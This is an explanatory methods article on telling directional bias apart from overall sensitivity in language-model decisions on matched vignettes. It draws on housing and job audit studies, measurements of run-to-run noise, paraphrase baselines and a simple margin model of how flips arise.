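# Directional bias and overall sensitivity in language-model answers: telling them apart and testing the difference with McNemar's test

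## Background: matched vignettes, flips and their direction

A matched-vignette test checks whether a decision depends on something that should not affect it. A researcher writes a vignette, which is a short case such as a patient summary or a loan application, and then makes a second version that differs in a single attribute, such as the patient's gender or the applicant's name. A language model decides on each version separately. If the two answers disagree, either the edit changed the decision or the model's answer to that case was already unstable without the edit.

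Researchers run these tests because people already use language models, or plan to, for screening job applicants, approving loans and deciding how soon a patient should see a doctor. A test can show both how often the answer changes (the model's overall sensitivity to the attribute) and whether the changes lean against one group (its directional bias). A model that changes its answer in 40% of cases may hurt women and men about equally, while one that changes its answer in only 2% of cases may hurt the woman in every case that changes. Some reports of bias tests give only one of these quantities. The omission does limited harm when discussing a single model, but much more when ranking several.

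### The four outcomes of a pair

Suppose a vignette describes a 58-year-old who has had chest pain since the morning, and the model must decide whether to refer the patient to a cardiologist the same day. The researcher writes the case once about a woman and once about a man. This edit, called the swap, changes the pronouns and the word "woman" but not the blood pressure, heart tracing or medical history. The model answers yes or no to each version, so a pair has four possible outcomes.

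| | Man referred | Man not referred |
|---|---|---|
| **Woman referred** | a | c |
| **Woman not referred** | b | d |

The count a is the number of pairs in which the model refers both patients, b the number in which it refers only the man, c the number in which it refers only the woman, and d the number in which it refers neither. The total number of pairs in the test is n = a + b + c + d. A pair counted in b or c is a flip, which statisticians call a discordant pair.

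Either group's losses can go into b, since exchanging the groups only reverses the signs. But researchers need a reason for counting one answer as the good one. A same-day referral for chest pain is easy to classify as good, but a recommendation for surgery is harder to classify because too much treatment can also cause harm. Without some ranking of the answers, a researcher can still count flips but cannot sort them into b and c.

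### Four measures from two counts

Researchers summarise b and c in several ways, and four of them matter here:

- The flip rate, (b + c)/n, is the share of all pairs on which the decision changes. It is the usual measure of overall sensitivity.
- The net difference, (b − c)/n, is the lean as a share of all pairs, in percentage points.
- The directional ratio, b/c, is the number of flips against one group for each flip against the other. A ratio of 1 means no lean.
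- The direction index, (b − c)/(b + c), is the lean as a share of the flips. It runs from −1 to +1, with 0 for no lean.

The ratio and the index contain the same information, because the index equals (ratio − 1)/(ratio + 1). The index is more stable, because the ratio is undefined when c is zero and can change a lot with a single extra flip when c is two or three.

A simple identity ties the measures together:

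net difference = flip rate × direction index

The number of flips, b + c, appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so it cancels. A net difference of 2 points can therefore come from a few flips that mostly go in one direction or from many flips split almost evenly between the two. The net difference can also never be larger than the flip rate.

Another identity splits the flips themselves:

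b + c = |b − c| + 2 · min(b, c)

If we pair each flip against a woman with a flip against a man until one kind runs out, the paired flips cancel. They number twice the smaller count. The remaining |b − c| flips all go in the same direction, and the net difference depends only on them, no matter how many flips cancel.

Four invented models make this concrete. Each one answers the same 1,000 pairs.

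| Model | b (against women) | c (against men) | Flip rate | Net difference | Directional ratio | Direction index | Flips that cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 20 | 6% | 2 points | 2.0 | 0.33 | 40 |
| Q | 70 | 50 | 12% | 2 points | 1.4 | 0.17 | 100 |
| R | 220 | 200 | 42% | 2 points | 1.1 | 0.05 | 400 |
| S | 245 | 175 | 42% | 7 points | 1.4 | 0.17 | 350 |

P, Q and R disadvantage women as a group equally, with 20 fewer women than men getting the referral in every thousand cases. Yet their ratios are 2.0, 1.4 and 1.1, so ranking the models by ratio would make P look the most biased and R nearly unbiased, even though R's answer depends on the patient's gender in 42% of cases. Q and S have the same ratio, 1.4, but Q flips 12% of pairs and S flips 42%, and the shortfall of women is 20 per thousand with Q and 70 with S.

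Which model is worst depends on what one wants to know. A hospital that cares about equal access across its patients would look at the net difference and would object most to S. A patient who wants to know whether the referral depends on gender would look at the flip rate. The ratio shows only which group probably lost out when the answer changed.

### Other meanings of "sensitivity" and "bias"

"Sensitivity" and "bias" have different meanings here than in signal-detection theory, the mathematical account of how an observer tells a signal from noise. In that theory, sensitivity is the ability to separate cases that contain the signal from cases that do not. Psychologists compute it by comparing how often the observer answers yes when the signal is present with how often the observer does so when it is absent. Bias is the observer's readiness to answer yes whatever the case. For the chest-pain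 model, sensitivity in this sense would be the ability to tell patients who need a cardiologist from patients who don't, so more of it is better, whereas more sensitivity to a gender swap is worse. A model that refers everybody has an extreme bias in the signal-detection sense but produces no flips.

The two approaches also need different data. Signal-detection measures require a correct answer for every case, and flips do not, which means that a model with a flip rate of zero may still be wrong about every patient. The closest thing to directional bias in signal-detection terms would be an observer who is readier to say yes to men than to women. (Doctors add a further meaning: the sensitivity of a medical test is the share of sick people it catches.)

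The net difference, one of the four measures, is a difference in group averages. The model refers (a + c)/n of the women and (a + b)/n of the men, so the gap is (b − c)/n. But these averages don't determine the flip rate. If a model refers 50% of the women and 52% of the men in matched cases, the flip rate could be anywhere from 2% to 98%, and P, Q and R would all fit. A gap in averages from real hospital records is even weaker evidence, because the women and men in the records differ in age, symptoms and much else that matched vignettes hold constant.

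### Gross and net measures in paired testing

Housing researchers encountered this distinction decades before language models existed. In a paired test, two people, one white and one from a minority group, pose as equally qualified customers and ask an agent about the same advertised home. Each then separately records how the agent treated them. *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* (Oh and Yinger, 2015) reports that scholars and community groups began running such tests in the 1950s. The US housing department has sponsored four national studies, in 1977, 1989, 2000 and 2012.

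These studies report a gross and a net measure. The gross measure is the share of tests in which the agent favoured the white tester, which is b/n when minority testers are the first group. The net measure subtracts the share in which the agent favoured the minority tester, giving the net difference, (b − c)/n. "Gross" in this literature therefore does not usually mean the flip rate, though usage varies. At a workshop on the 2000 study, the economist Joseph Altonji added the shares for the two directions and called the sum, which is the flip rate, the gross discrimination rate, according to the National Research Council's *Measuring Housing Discrimination in a National Study* (2002).

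Job audits work the same way, with matched applicants in place of customers. The counts for Black and white applicants in three cities come from a 1993 chapter by Heckman and Peter Siegelman and are reprinted in Heckman's *Detecting Discrimination* (1998). For housing in 2012, NLIHC's *Minority Renters Face Discrimination in Housing Search* (2013) gives rental results in both directions, and the homebuyer results in both directions can be calculated from figures in Oh and Yinger. The last three columns below are calculated from these published numbers.

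| Tests | Against the minority tester | Against the white tester | Flip rate | Net difference (points) | Directional ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs, Chicago (197 audits) | 9.6% | 4.6% | 14.2% | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| Jobs, Washington (241 audits) | 19.1% | 5.8% | 24.9% | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| Jobs, Denver (145 audits) | 4.8% | 8.3% | 13.1% | −3.4 | 0.6 |
| Black renters, told of more units | 27.5% | 18.5% | 46.0% | 9.0 | 1.5 |
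| Black renters, shown more units | 16.9% | 14.1% | 31.0% | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Hispanic renters, shown more units | 18.9% | 12.9% | 31.8% | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Black homebuyers, shown more homes | 37% | 28% | 65% | 9 | 1.3 |
| Hispanic homebuyers, shown more homes | 34% | 33% | 67% | 1 | 1.0 |

Chicago and Denver have nearly the same flip rate but lean in opposite directions. Heckman pointed out that employers in both cities treated the two applicants alike about 86% of the time, and saw only a slight preference for white applicants in the rest. But the rate of equal treatment is one minus the flip rate, so it could not have distinguished the two cities. The evidence for Denver's lean is weak in any case, because it rests on 19 flips. Twelve of them went against the white applicant, and ten of those twelve came from a single pair of testers. McNemar's test, explained in "Testing direction within one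 model", assesses whether a split of that size could be due to chance.

The homebuyer tests illustrate the same point, and there were far more of them. Agents showed one tester more homes than the other in about two-thirds of the tests, whether the minority tester was Black or Hispanic. The lean was 9 points against Black buyers and 1 point against Hispanic buyers, and only the first differed reliably from zero. The flip rates are so high partly because a single extra home counts as a difference.

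Based on Oh and Yinger's figures, the share of rental tests in which Black and white testers inspected different numbers of units barely changed, from 48% in 1977 to 49% in 1989, while the net measure rose from 6 points to 19. Some of that rise may come from the study design, because in 1977 the Black tester always visited rental agents first, and the first visitor may find more units still available.

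Researchers have argued for years about which measure to believe. The gross measure includes differences caused by chance. For example, an apartment may go to someone else between the two visits, and the test then records a difference that has nothing to do with race. For *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012*, Turner, Santos and colleagues (2013) ran more than 8,000 tests in 28 metropolitan areas. They gave gross measures less weight than earlier national studies had, because gross measures contain a lot of random variation, and treated the net measure as a conservative lower bound. Subtracting the tests that favoured minority testers removes the chance differences, but it also removes any cases in which agents favoured minorities on purpose.

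At the workshop on the 2000 study, the researchers held that the gross measure, rather than the net, would be the right one if the two testers matched perfectly and met identical circumstances, because no chance differences would be left to subtract. They conceded that nobody could run this experiment with people. Altonji added that the net measure can also mislead, by overstating discrimination when testers differ in uncontrolled ways that correlate with race. Heckman had raised a related objection that hiring rates can differ without discrimination if employers hire anyone above a fixed standard and the qualities the audit leaves uncontrolled vary more in one group than in the other.

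A matched-vignette test comes close to the experiment that the workshop thought impossible. The same model reads both versions, the text is identical apart from the swap, and no apartment can be taken off the market between the two readings. Chance can still affect the results, because many models give different answers to the same text on different runs (see "Flips that happen without the swap"). A version of Heckman's concern may also apply if a name leads the model to infer an age or a social class that the vignette never mentions.

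Survey statisticians use a pair of measures that matches even more closely. To check a survey's quality, interviewers ask the same people the same yes-or-no question twice. Ghosh (2011), in *Reinterview*, describes the US Census Bureau's model, in which the gross difference rate counts every changed answer and the net difference rate lets changes in opposite directions offset each other. The first is the flip rate, and the second is the size of the net difference. Statisticians use the gross rate to estimate random variation in people's answers and the net rate to estimate systematic error.

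### A recent audit that counts flips without direction

Tests of language models do not always keep both numbers. A broad and careful example is ICE-Guard, which Basu and Chakraborty built and ran on 11 models in February 2026 (*When Names Change Verdicts*, 2026). It has 3,000 vignettes in ten fields, from criminal sentencing to customer service, and three kinds of swap. A demographic swap changes James Smith to Jamal Washington, an authority swap replaces a Harvard study with one from a community college, and a framing swap replaces "95% survived" with "5% died". In the ordinary setting, where the model only gives its decision, each model answered about 300 vignettes, roughly 100 of them demographic.

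Basu and Chakraborty recorded whether the decision differed between the two versions of each pair, and reported the share of pairs where it did as the flip rate. It averaged 2.2% for demographic swaps, 5.8% for authority and 5.0% for framing. From this they concluded that researchers have paid too much attention to demographics alone. That is a reasonable conclusion about sensitivity, although 100 pairs per model is a small sample.

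The flip rate gives only an upper limit on directional bias. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5 had no demographic flips, so they showed no lean in that sample. Qwen3-32B had the highest demographic rate, 5.0%, or five flips in a hundred. Those five could have split three to two, or all gone against the same group. The range is wider in a follow-up that used real criminal records of Florida defendants from the COMPAS data published by the news organisation ProPublica. There GPT-5.2 changed its recommendation on 15 of 200 demographic pairs, or 7.5%. The net difference is 7.5 percentage points if all 15 flips were harsher on the same group, but only half a point if they split eight to seven.

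The missing direction also weakens one of the audit's reassuring results. Basu and Chakraborty measured a noise level of about 5% on 300 control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a synonym. They found demographic flip rates below that level in all ten fields and inferred that protections against demographic bias are broadly effective. But a model that flipped on 4% of pairs, always against the same group, would pass this check despite a net difference of 4 percentage points, twice that of P, Q or R.

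The same gap affects the test of the remedy, in which the model only extracts the facts of a case and a fixed rule makes the decision. The remedy cut the overall flip rate of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 6.0% to 1.7%. That drop could come mostly from flips that had been cancelling each other out, in which case the lean would hardly have changed. For Kimi-K2.5 the rate fell to zero, so there were no flips left to lean in either direction.

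The published flip rates don't show direction, even for authority swaps, where most people would guess it. In finance, 22.6% of authority pairs flipped. In Basu and Chakraborty's example, a model recommends buying a stock when a JP Morgan analyst endorses it and holding it when the same endorsement comes from a retail investor's blog. The rate would still be 22.6% if half the flips had favoured the blog. Some tasks offer three options, so sorting the flips by direction would require ranking the answers, but for sentencing the order is clearly diversion, probation, incarceration. Basu and Chakraborty have released the vignettes and the code, so anyone with access to the models could rerun the pairs and count the flips in each direction (b and c).

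## Flips that happen without the swap: run-to-run noise and sensitivity to wording

A flip can have three causes. The patient's gender may have changed the decision. The change in wording may have done so, in which case replacing some other word could have had the same effect. Or the model's answer to that vignette may vary between runs even when the text stays the same. One answer to each version cannot separate these causes, so researchers need a second comparison that keeps gender fixed. They can rerun the identical text to measure the instability floor (how often the decision changes on unchanged input), or reword the vignette while trying to keep its meaning.

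### Why identical text can get different answers

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every possible token and normally draws the next one at random, favouring high scores. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time.

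Setting the temperature to 0 often doesn't make a hosted model's answers repeatable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compares repeated verdicts from two OpenAI models that graded other models' answers. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini was still inconsistent on 7 of 29 questions.

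The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, a computer may calculate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, traced most of the variation in hosted models to batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. Batch size changes with other people's traffic and affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The laboratory sent one prompt about Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in Queens and 8 in New York City. When the laboratory rewrote the calculations so that batch size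 no longer affected the results, all 1,000 responses were identical. The rewritten version was slower, taking 42 seconds in a speed test on a smaller model, compared with 26 for the ordinary one.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attributed the changing order to the timing of parallel threads on the chip. Later evidence favours the batch explanation. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran the same texts through a small model twice, one at a time, and found no changes. When they ran each text in a batch of 32, the top-scoring token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, and at each of those steps the two leading tokens had almost tied. There were no changes when numbers were stored at higher precision.

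Rounding matters most when the model is nearly undecided, so it may be a minor concern for a test that asks for a single yes or no. It is a greater concern for models that reason at length first, because one different word early on can change the rest of the argument. Yuan's group ran the same benchmarks at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On competition mathematics, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, compared with under 2 for an ordinary model of the same size.

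*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports that four of five hosted decision models repeated every choice when they received the same requests twice, and the fifth repeated 96% of them. But a few reruns can miss instability that appears only at certain batch sizes or text lengths. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a Qwen model's answer to one prompt changed with a batch of 8 but not with batches of 32 or 128. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that one model's scores did not depend on batch size for texts of 512 tokens but shifted at more than half the steps for texts of 256. Researchers therefore have to measure how often answers flip without the swap on the vignettes and system they are studying.

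### What the floor contributes to a flip rate

Suppose that for one vignette the model refers the woman with probability p and the man with probability q, and that each run is an independent draw. Two runs on the woman's version disagree if the first is a yes and the second a no, or the other way round. The floor for her version is therefore

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This is zero when the model always gives the same answer, and it peaks at 50% when p is one half. The floor for the man's version is 2q(1 − q).

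Now run each version once. A flip happens if the model refers only the woman or only the man, which has probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

The average of the two floors is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), or p + q − p² − q². Subtracting this from the flip probability leaves p² + q² − 2pq, which is (q − p)². If δ stands for q − p, the effect of the swap on this vignette, then

expected flip rate = average of the two floors + δ²

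Over a set of vignettes the same formula holds with averages on the right-hand side. Three cases show how it behaves.

| Woman referred (p) | Man referred (q) | Floor, woman's version | Floor, man's version | Average floor | δ² | Expected flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

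In the first two rows, the man's chance of a referral is 10 points higher than the woman's, but this adds only one point to the flip rate. In the first and third rows, p is exactly one half, so the expected flip rate is 50% whatever q is. A researcher who had measured the floor only on the woman's version would see no excess in either row, even though the third has a gap of 40 points. A flip rate at or below the floor is therefore not evidence that the swap has no effect. Researchers need to measure the floor on both versions, and even then the excess measures only the square of the effect.

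Small effects are hard to find this way. With 1,000 vignettes, an average floor of 12% and a 10-point effect on every vignette, the expected flip rate is 13%. Chance alone moves a rate of that size by about one point from one set of vignettes to another, so the one-point excess would be easy to miss.

The net difference is a much better measure because run-to-run noise adds equally to b and c and cancels on average. The chance that the model refers only the man, minus the chance that it refers only the woman, is q(1 − p) − p(1 − q) = q − p. In the example with 1,000 vignettes, the expected net difference is 10 points, again with chance variation of about one point. The net difference fails when the swap helps women on some vignettes and hurts them on others, because those effects cancel. "Testing direction within one model" describes a simulation of that case.

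In Basu and Chakraborty's audit, demographic flip rates were below the noise level. By the same formula, that would not rule out an effect even if the flips had split evenly between the groups.

### Floors on sixteen patient vignettes

In August and September 2026, six models repeatedly answered the same 16 synthetic patient vignettes, with the text unchanged between runs. Five models completed ten runs each, and Claude Sonnet 5 completed six. Each run produced six yes-or-no decisions per vignette, including whether to admit the patient, escalate to intensive care or give an opioid. The floor is the share of all pairs of runs in which a decision differed. The four models that ran on a local computer also completed five runs at temperature 0. The last column shows how often two majority decisions, each taken from five runs, disagree.

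| Model | Floor, default settings | Floor, temperature 0 | Floor, majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.5% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (hosted) | 6.7% | not run | too few runs |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (hosted) | 8.7% | not run | 5.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.5% | 0% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5% | 0% | 11.3% |
| Phi-3 mini | 23.7% | 2.7% | 15.2% |

Qwen3 4B and Phi-3 mini are nearly the same size, but their noise floors are at opposite ends of the range, so size was a poor guide to these floors. It is therefore risky to use one model's floor for another model, or one floor for every decision. Claude Haiku's floor ranged from 2.2% for intensive care to 17.9% for whether to add a caution about controlled substances. A 10% flip rate after a swap would be well above the noise for the first decision and well below it for the second. The prompt gave no criteria for the caution, so some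 of the instability there may come from the vagueness of the question. Haiku gave the same answer in all ten runs for 75 of the 96 combinations of vignette and decision, so its whole floor came from the other 21.

Temperature 0 removed the noise completely for three of the four local models, but not for gpt-oss-20b, which is hosted by the company Groq. Its floor fell from 10.0% at temperature 1 to 2.4% at temperature 0. Groq's service returned 48 different configuration identifiers over 400 calls, which is consistent with server conditions varying between requests.

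Majority voting cut Haiku's floor by 39%, although with so few vignettes the true reduction could be anywhere from 18% to 64%. But voting also changes the size of the effect being measured. If a swap raises the chance of a referral from 0.5 to 0.6, the chance that a majority of five runs gives a referral rises from 0.50 to 0.68, nearly double the effect. If the swap raises the chance from 0.1 to 0.2, the majority's chance rises only from about 0.01 to 0.06, half the effect. Temperature 0 distorts the effect even more. For a one-word answer, the model always gives the more likely word, so a shift from 0.1 to 0.4 doesn't change the decision, while a shift from 0.45 to 0.55 flips it every time. A hospital that plans to run a model at its default settings therefore needs a test at those settings, with the noise left in.

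These results show that floors can differ about ninefold between models on the same cases, but they don't support a ranking of the models. They come from only sixteen vignettes. An earlier pass over four vignettes had put Haiku's floor at 13.6%, and the 95% interval around the later figure still runs from 5.6% to 11.7%. Default settings differed between models, and the software that called the two Claude models did not report their settings or confirm, beyond a label, which models had answered. The local models were all small.

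In a pilot on four of the vignettes, 5 of 24 decisions differed between two versions with the same patient description. The largest demographic contrast, with a Black woman on Medicaid, changed 6 of 24, which would have looked like bias without that comparison. Some of the five differences may have come from wording rather than run-to-run noise, because the model had refused one of the reference prompts and the researchers had sent it again with an added explanation that the cases were synthetic.

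### Comparing a swap with a paraphrase

Rerunning identical text cannot show how a model responds to harmless edits, so Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) used paraphrases in *Compared to What?*. They took 919 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions built around patient vignettes, and left out any in which gender matters to the diagnosis. An 8-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions after a gender swap. When GPT-5.2 instead reworded one randomly chosen sentence in each original question without changing the patient's gender, the DeepSeek model changed its answer on 14.1%.

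In vignettes, that is about 137 changed answers after gender swaps and 130 after paraphrases. Without the paraphrase count, the 137 changes would look like strong evidence that gender affects diagnosis. With it, that evidence is much weaker. The similar counts don't show that the two rates are equal, though. The reported p-value of 0.27 implies that the true excess of gender-swap changes over paraphrase changes could be anywhere from about −2 to +3.5 percentage points. A 70-billion-parameter version changed fewer answers overall, 7.4% after gender swaps and 6.0% after paraphrases, but its excess was statistically significant (p = 0.038). So the larger model seems to respond slightly more to gender than to rewording, with a difference of about 13 vignettes out of 919.

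The comparison is only fair if the paraphrase changes about as much text as the swap. When Yang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether patients could manage their condition at home, paraphrases that altered 5% of the tokens changed 6% of the answers, and paraphrases that altered 60% changed 14%. A gender swap may alter one or two words, so it would look harmless next to a heavy rewrite. The researchers therefore measured the share of tokens that each edit changed and had GPT-5.2 try up to 50 times to produce a paraphrase that changed the same share. In one vignette, the swap altered a single token, and the matching paraphrase turned a "somewhat intense" ache into a "fairly intense" one.

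They then used the method to reanalyse MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient vignettes. Its creators had reported that edits to gender and style affected language models more than they affected human experts. The new analysis covered two Llama models, three yes-or-no questions about care and four kinds of edit: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding hesitant language and adding colourful language. Each combination was tested on five measures of change, for a total of 120 tests. Only 5 were significant after correction for multiple testing, and all 5 involved colourful language on the smaller model. No gender edit changed the answers detectably more than a paraphrase did.

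Those 120 tests are 24 comparisons measured five ways, on only 100 vignettes, so they could easily have missed small effects. The method does detect large ones, since the gender swap changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's when the researchers asked whether the patient was male. Two of the five measures also used the models' probabilities for yes and no, which can reveal a shift too small to change the answer, and these measures showed no gender effect either.

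Hesitant language changed 12 percentage points more of the smaller model's answers about managing at home than a fixed, irrelevant opening sentence did, but the same share as a paraphrase of similar length. Length matching was nearly exact for gender edits but often fell short for the long style edits, so the five positive results for colourful language deserve some caution.

On the same vignettes, the edit changed the answers more than run-to-run noise, measured by repeatedly sampling the original text, in 14 of the 24 combinations. In only 2 of those 14 did it also change them more than paraphrasing did. Gender swaps on the larger model had a larger effect than repeated sampling for two of the three questions, but not a larger effect than paraphrasing for any of them. Yang and colleagues point out that the paraphrase test is also statistically more demanding, so sensitivity to wording may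 not explain the whole drop from 14 to 2.

### Whether paraphrases set the bar too high

A paraphrase may change the meaning of a vignette. "Fairly intense" could strike a doctor as slightly worse than "somewhat intense", and a model that changes its answer may be responding to a real clinical difference. If many paraphrases are like this, they cause more flips than rewording that preserves the meaning would, and the extra flips can hide a real effect of gender. Yang and colleagues accept this and therefore call their tests conservative.

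Flips caused by rewording matter more when the effect being tested is small. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also used paraphrases as a baseline, testing three small models on dilemmas from medicine, law and personal life. Retelling a case to stress certain values changed between 36% and 47% of the decisions, depending on the model, compared with 18% to 21.5% for paraphrases. More vivid wording changed no more decisions than paraphrases did. Strong effects can evidently be detected even when the baseline is high. But Hwang's group wrote the value-laden versions to favour the option the model had not chosen at first, which makes flips likely. A gender effect of one or two percentage points would be much harder to detect.

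The objection therefore weakens the null results more than the positive ones. The MedPerturb gender results support the conclusion that changing gender caused no more flips than paraphrasing, but not that gender had no effect. The 70-billion-parameter model's excess flips on MedQA appeared despite the strict comparison.

These comparisons also ignore direction, which is a bigger limitation for the study of bias. When models guessed people's occupations, Yang and colleagues found a consistent gender lean with very few extra flips (discussed in the next section). Their reanalysis of DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions about people, raises the same problem. On average, the larger Llama model favoured Black people over otherwise identical white people by enough to raise a 50% chance of a yes to 73%. None of the 14 demographic contrasts changed the answers significantly more than paraphrases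 did, but the measures used treat a shift towards yes the same as a shift towards no. Paraphrases that moved some answers towards yes and others towards no could therefore match the size of the race edit's effect without favouring either answer overall.

### Which comparison answers which question

Researchers should compare a swap with reruns of the identical text, for both versions and separately for each decision, to find out whether it affects a model's answers at all. They also need paraphrases of the same length to find out whether the model is more sensitive to gender than to other small edits. This second comparison matters to someone who has to fix the model. If a synonym changes as many referrals as the patient's gender does, the model is sensitive to wording in general, and a remedy aimed only at gender would leave most of the problem unsolved.

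To find out whether women are referred less often, researchers have to compare b with c. Run-to-run noise adds equally to both counts, but the wording of the swap may not. For example, the word "woman" might lower the chance of a referral through some quirk of the text that has little to do with how the model treats female patients in general. Women whose records contain that word would still get fewer referrals. Researchers can check whether the bias extends to other records by marking gender in several ways, such as with a first name in one set of vignettes and only pronouns in another.

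## Why direction and sensitivity can vary independently

Mathematically, the flip rate and the direction index can vary separately. Of the four invented models in the background section, R and S have the same flip rate but different direction indices, while Q and S have the same direction index but very different flip rates.

Direction and sensitivity are not fully independent, because the net difference can't exceed the flip rate, and with no flips there is no direction to measure. A model that gives nearly everyone the same answer also can't flip often. If it refers 97% of the women and 97% of the men, at most 6% of the pairs can differ. A low flip rate doesn't guarantee fairness, and *Belief-Sim* (2026) gives the same warning about its own tests of demographic swaps.

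The two measures can vary independently, but they may still be correlated, as height and weight are. If a gender swap always pushed decisions the same way, every flip would go against the same group (leaving noise aside), and the flip rate would equal the net difference. For the measures to vary independently, something must make a model flip often without favoring one group much, or favor one group without flipping often.

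### Margins and shifts

The margin model is a simple mathematical model that shows how direction and sensitivity can vary independently. It uses each vignette's log-odds of a yes, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance of a yes, 1 means 73%, 2 means 88% and −2 means 12%. At temperature 0, the language model refers the patient whenever the log-odds are above 0, so a vignette's log-odds are its margin from that threshold.

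Let x be the margin for the man's version, and let s be the amount by which the margin falls when the patient is a woman. The language model refers only the man if s is positive and x lies between 0 and s, because x is then above 0 but x − s is not. It refers only the woman if s is negative and x lies between s and 0. In every other vignette the answer stays the same, even if the swap changes the margin a lot.

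The number of flips therefore depends on how many vignettes lie close to the threshold. Call their density h, the share of vignettes per unit of log-odds. If h is 0.05, a shift of 0.3 on every vignette flips 0.05 × 0.3 = 1.5% of the pairs. In practice the shift will differ between vignettes, so let μ be its average and σ its standard deviation. For small shifts,

net difference ≈ h × μ

flip rate ≈ h × average of |s|

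Positive and negative shifts cancel in the net difference and add up in the flip rate. Dividing one by the other gives the direction index, which is about μ divided by the average of |s|. The density cancels. If the shifts follow a normal distribution,

average of |s| = σ√(2/π) · exp(−μ²/2σ²) + μ · [1 − 2Φ(−μ/σ)]

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The index, and with it the directional ratio, then depends only on μ/σ. As long as μ is much smaller than σ, the average of |s| is close to 0.8σ whatever μ is. The flip rate then mostly follows the spread of the shifts, while the net difference follows their average.

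The table applies these formulas to 10,000 pairs.

| Average shift μ | Spread σ | Density h | b (against women) | c (against men) | Flip rate | Net difference | Directional ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.05 | 100 | 0 | 1.0% | 1 point | undefined |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.05 | 253 | 153 | 4.1% | 1 point | 1.65 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.05 | 451 | 351 | 8.0% | 1 point | 1.28 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.05 | 315 | 115 | 4.3% | 2 points | 2.74 |
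| 0.2 | 1 | 0.10 | 507 | 307 | 8.1% | 2 points | 1.65 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 199 | 199 | 4.0% | 0 points | 1.00 |

Doubling the spread from 1 to 2 adds 198 flips in each direction. The flip rate roughly doubles and the ratio falls from 1.65 to 1.28, but the shortfall of women stays at 100 per 10,000. Doubling the average shift instead doubles the shortfall and barely changes the flip rate, which rises from 4.1% to 4.3%. Doubling the density doubles the flip rate and the shortfall together and leaves the ratio alone. (The section "What a ratio of flips hides when models are compared" takes up what this means for rankings.)

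The effect of swapping the patient's gender can vary with the medical problem. The swap might lower the chance of a referral for chest pain and raise it for abdominal pain. The effect can also vary with wording, if the word "woman" happens to affect some texts more than others.

Run-to-run noise has the same effect as spread. If each run adds an independent random amount with standard deviation τ to the log-odds, the total spread becomes √(σ² + 2τ²), because both versions of the vignette contribute noise. Drawing a yes or no at temperature 1 is equivalent to adding noise with a standard deviation of about 1.8. For μ = 0.2 and σ = 1, that raises the total spread to about 2.75 and lowers the ratio from 1.65 to about 1.2, while the net difference stays the same. Two researchers testing the same language model at different temperatures could therefore report quite different ratios for the same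 shortfall of women.

These formulas are approximations that assume the density is about the same across the range of the shifts, which gets less plausible as the shifts or the noise grow. They also assume that the size of a shift is unrelated to the margin. If the swap lowered the log-odds mostly in clear-cut cases, the average shift over all vignettes could be large without causing any flips, because flips depend on the average shift among close cases.

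### Shifts that flip few answers

Yang and colleagues found a consistent shift in log-odds but hardly any flipped answers when they tested two Qwen3 models on Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They selected 4,472 biographies, with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, and asked the models which of the two professions each person had. They then swapped the gender in each text and measured the change in the log-odds of "professor", relative to a paraphrase that altered the same share of the text.

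Changing the subject of a biography from a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models. In the larger model, Qwen3-32B, the gender swap changed the answer for only 0.7 percentage points more of the biographies than the paraphrase did, a difference of about 31 biographies. Someone who counted only changed answers would have concluded that the model was almost unbiased.

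This is because very few biographies had log-odds near the threshold. A shift of 0.5 would cut an even chance of "professor" to 38%, but the log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20, and at log-odds of 15 the same shift changes the probability by less than one in a million. The margin model's estimate is about the right size. If the log-odds were normally distributed around the threshold with that standard deviation, the density at the threshold, h, would be between 0.020 and 0.027, and a uniform shift of 0.5 would flip 1.0% to 1.3% of the answers. The true density there is probably lower, since most professors should lie well to one side of the threshold and most nurses well to the other.

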